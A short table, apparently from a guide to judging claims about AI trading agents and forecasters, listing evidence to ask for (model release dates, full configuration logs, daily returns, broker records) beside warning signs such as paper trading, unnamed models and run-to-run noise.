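| Model name, release date and the date of every input | Only results from after the model's release count. If the model is unnamed, no backtest counts |
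| Log of every configuration, including failures | 100 tries, or 1,000 if an agent searched automatically, with Sharpe ratios that vary as much as luck alone would cause |
| Daily returns of the agent and its benchmark | A quarter more data than the formula for normal returns requires |
| Exposure to the market and to known styles | The benchmark is an equal-weight portfolio of the agent's own stock list |
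| Repeated runs, and a count of failed or cut-off model replies | A gap of less than 13 points between two single runs is noise |
| Broker or exchange records of real orders | The record is paper trading |
| For forecasts, the market price at each forecast and the event behind each question | The forecaster has no lead over the market, and all questions about one event count as one |
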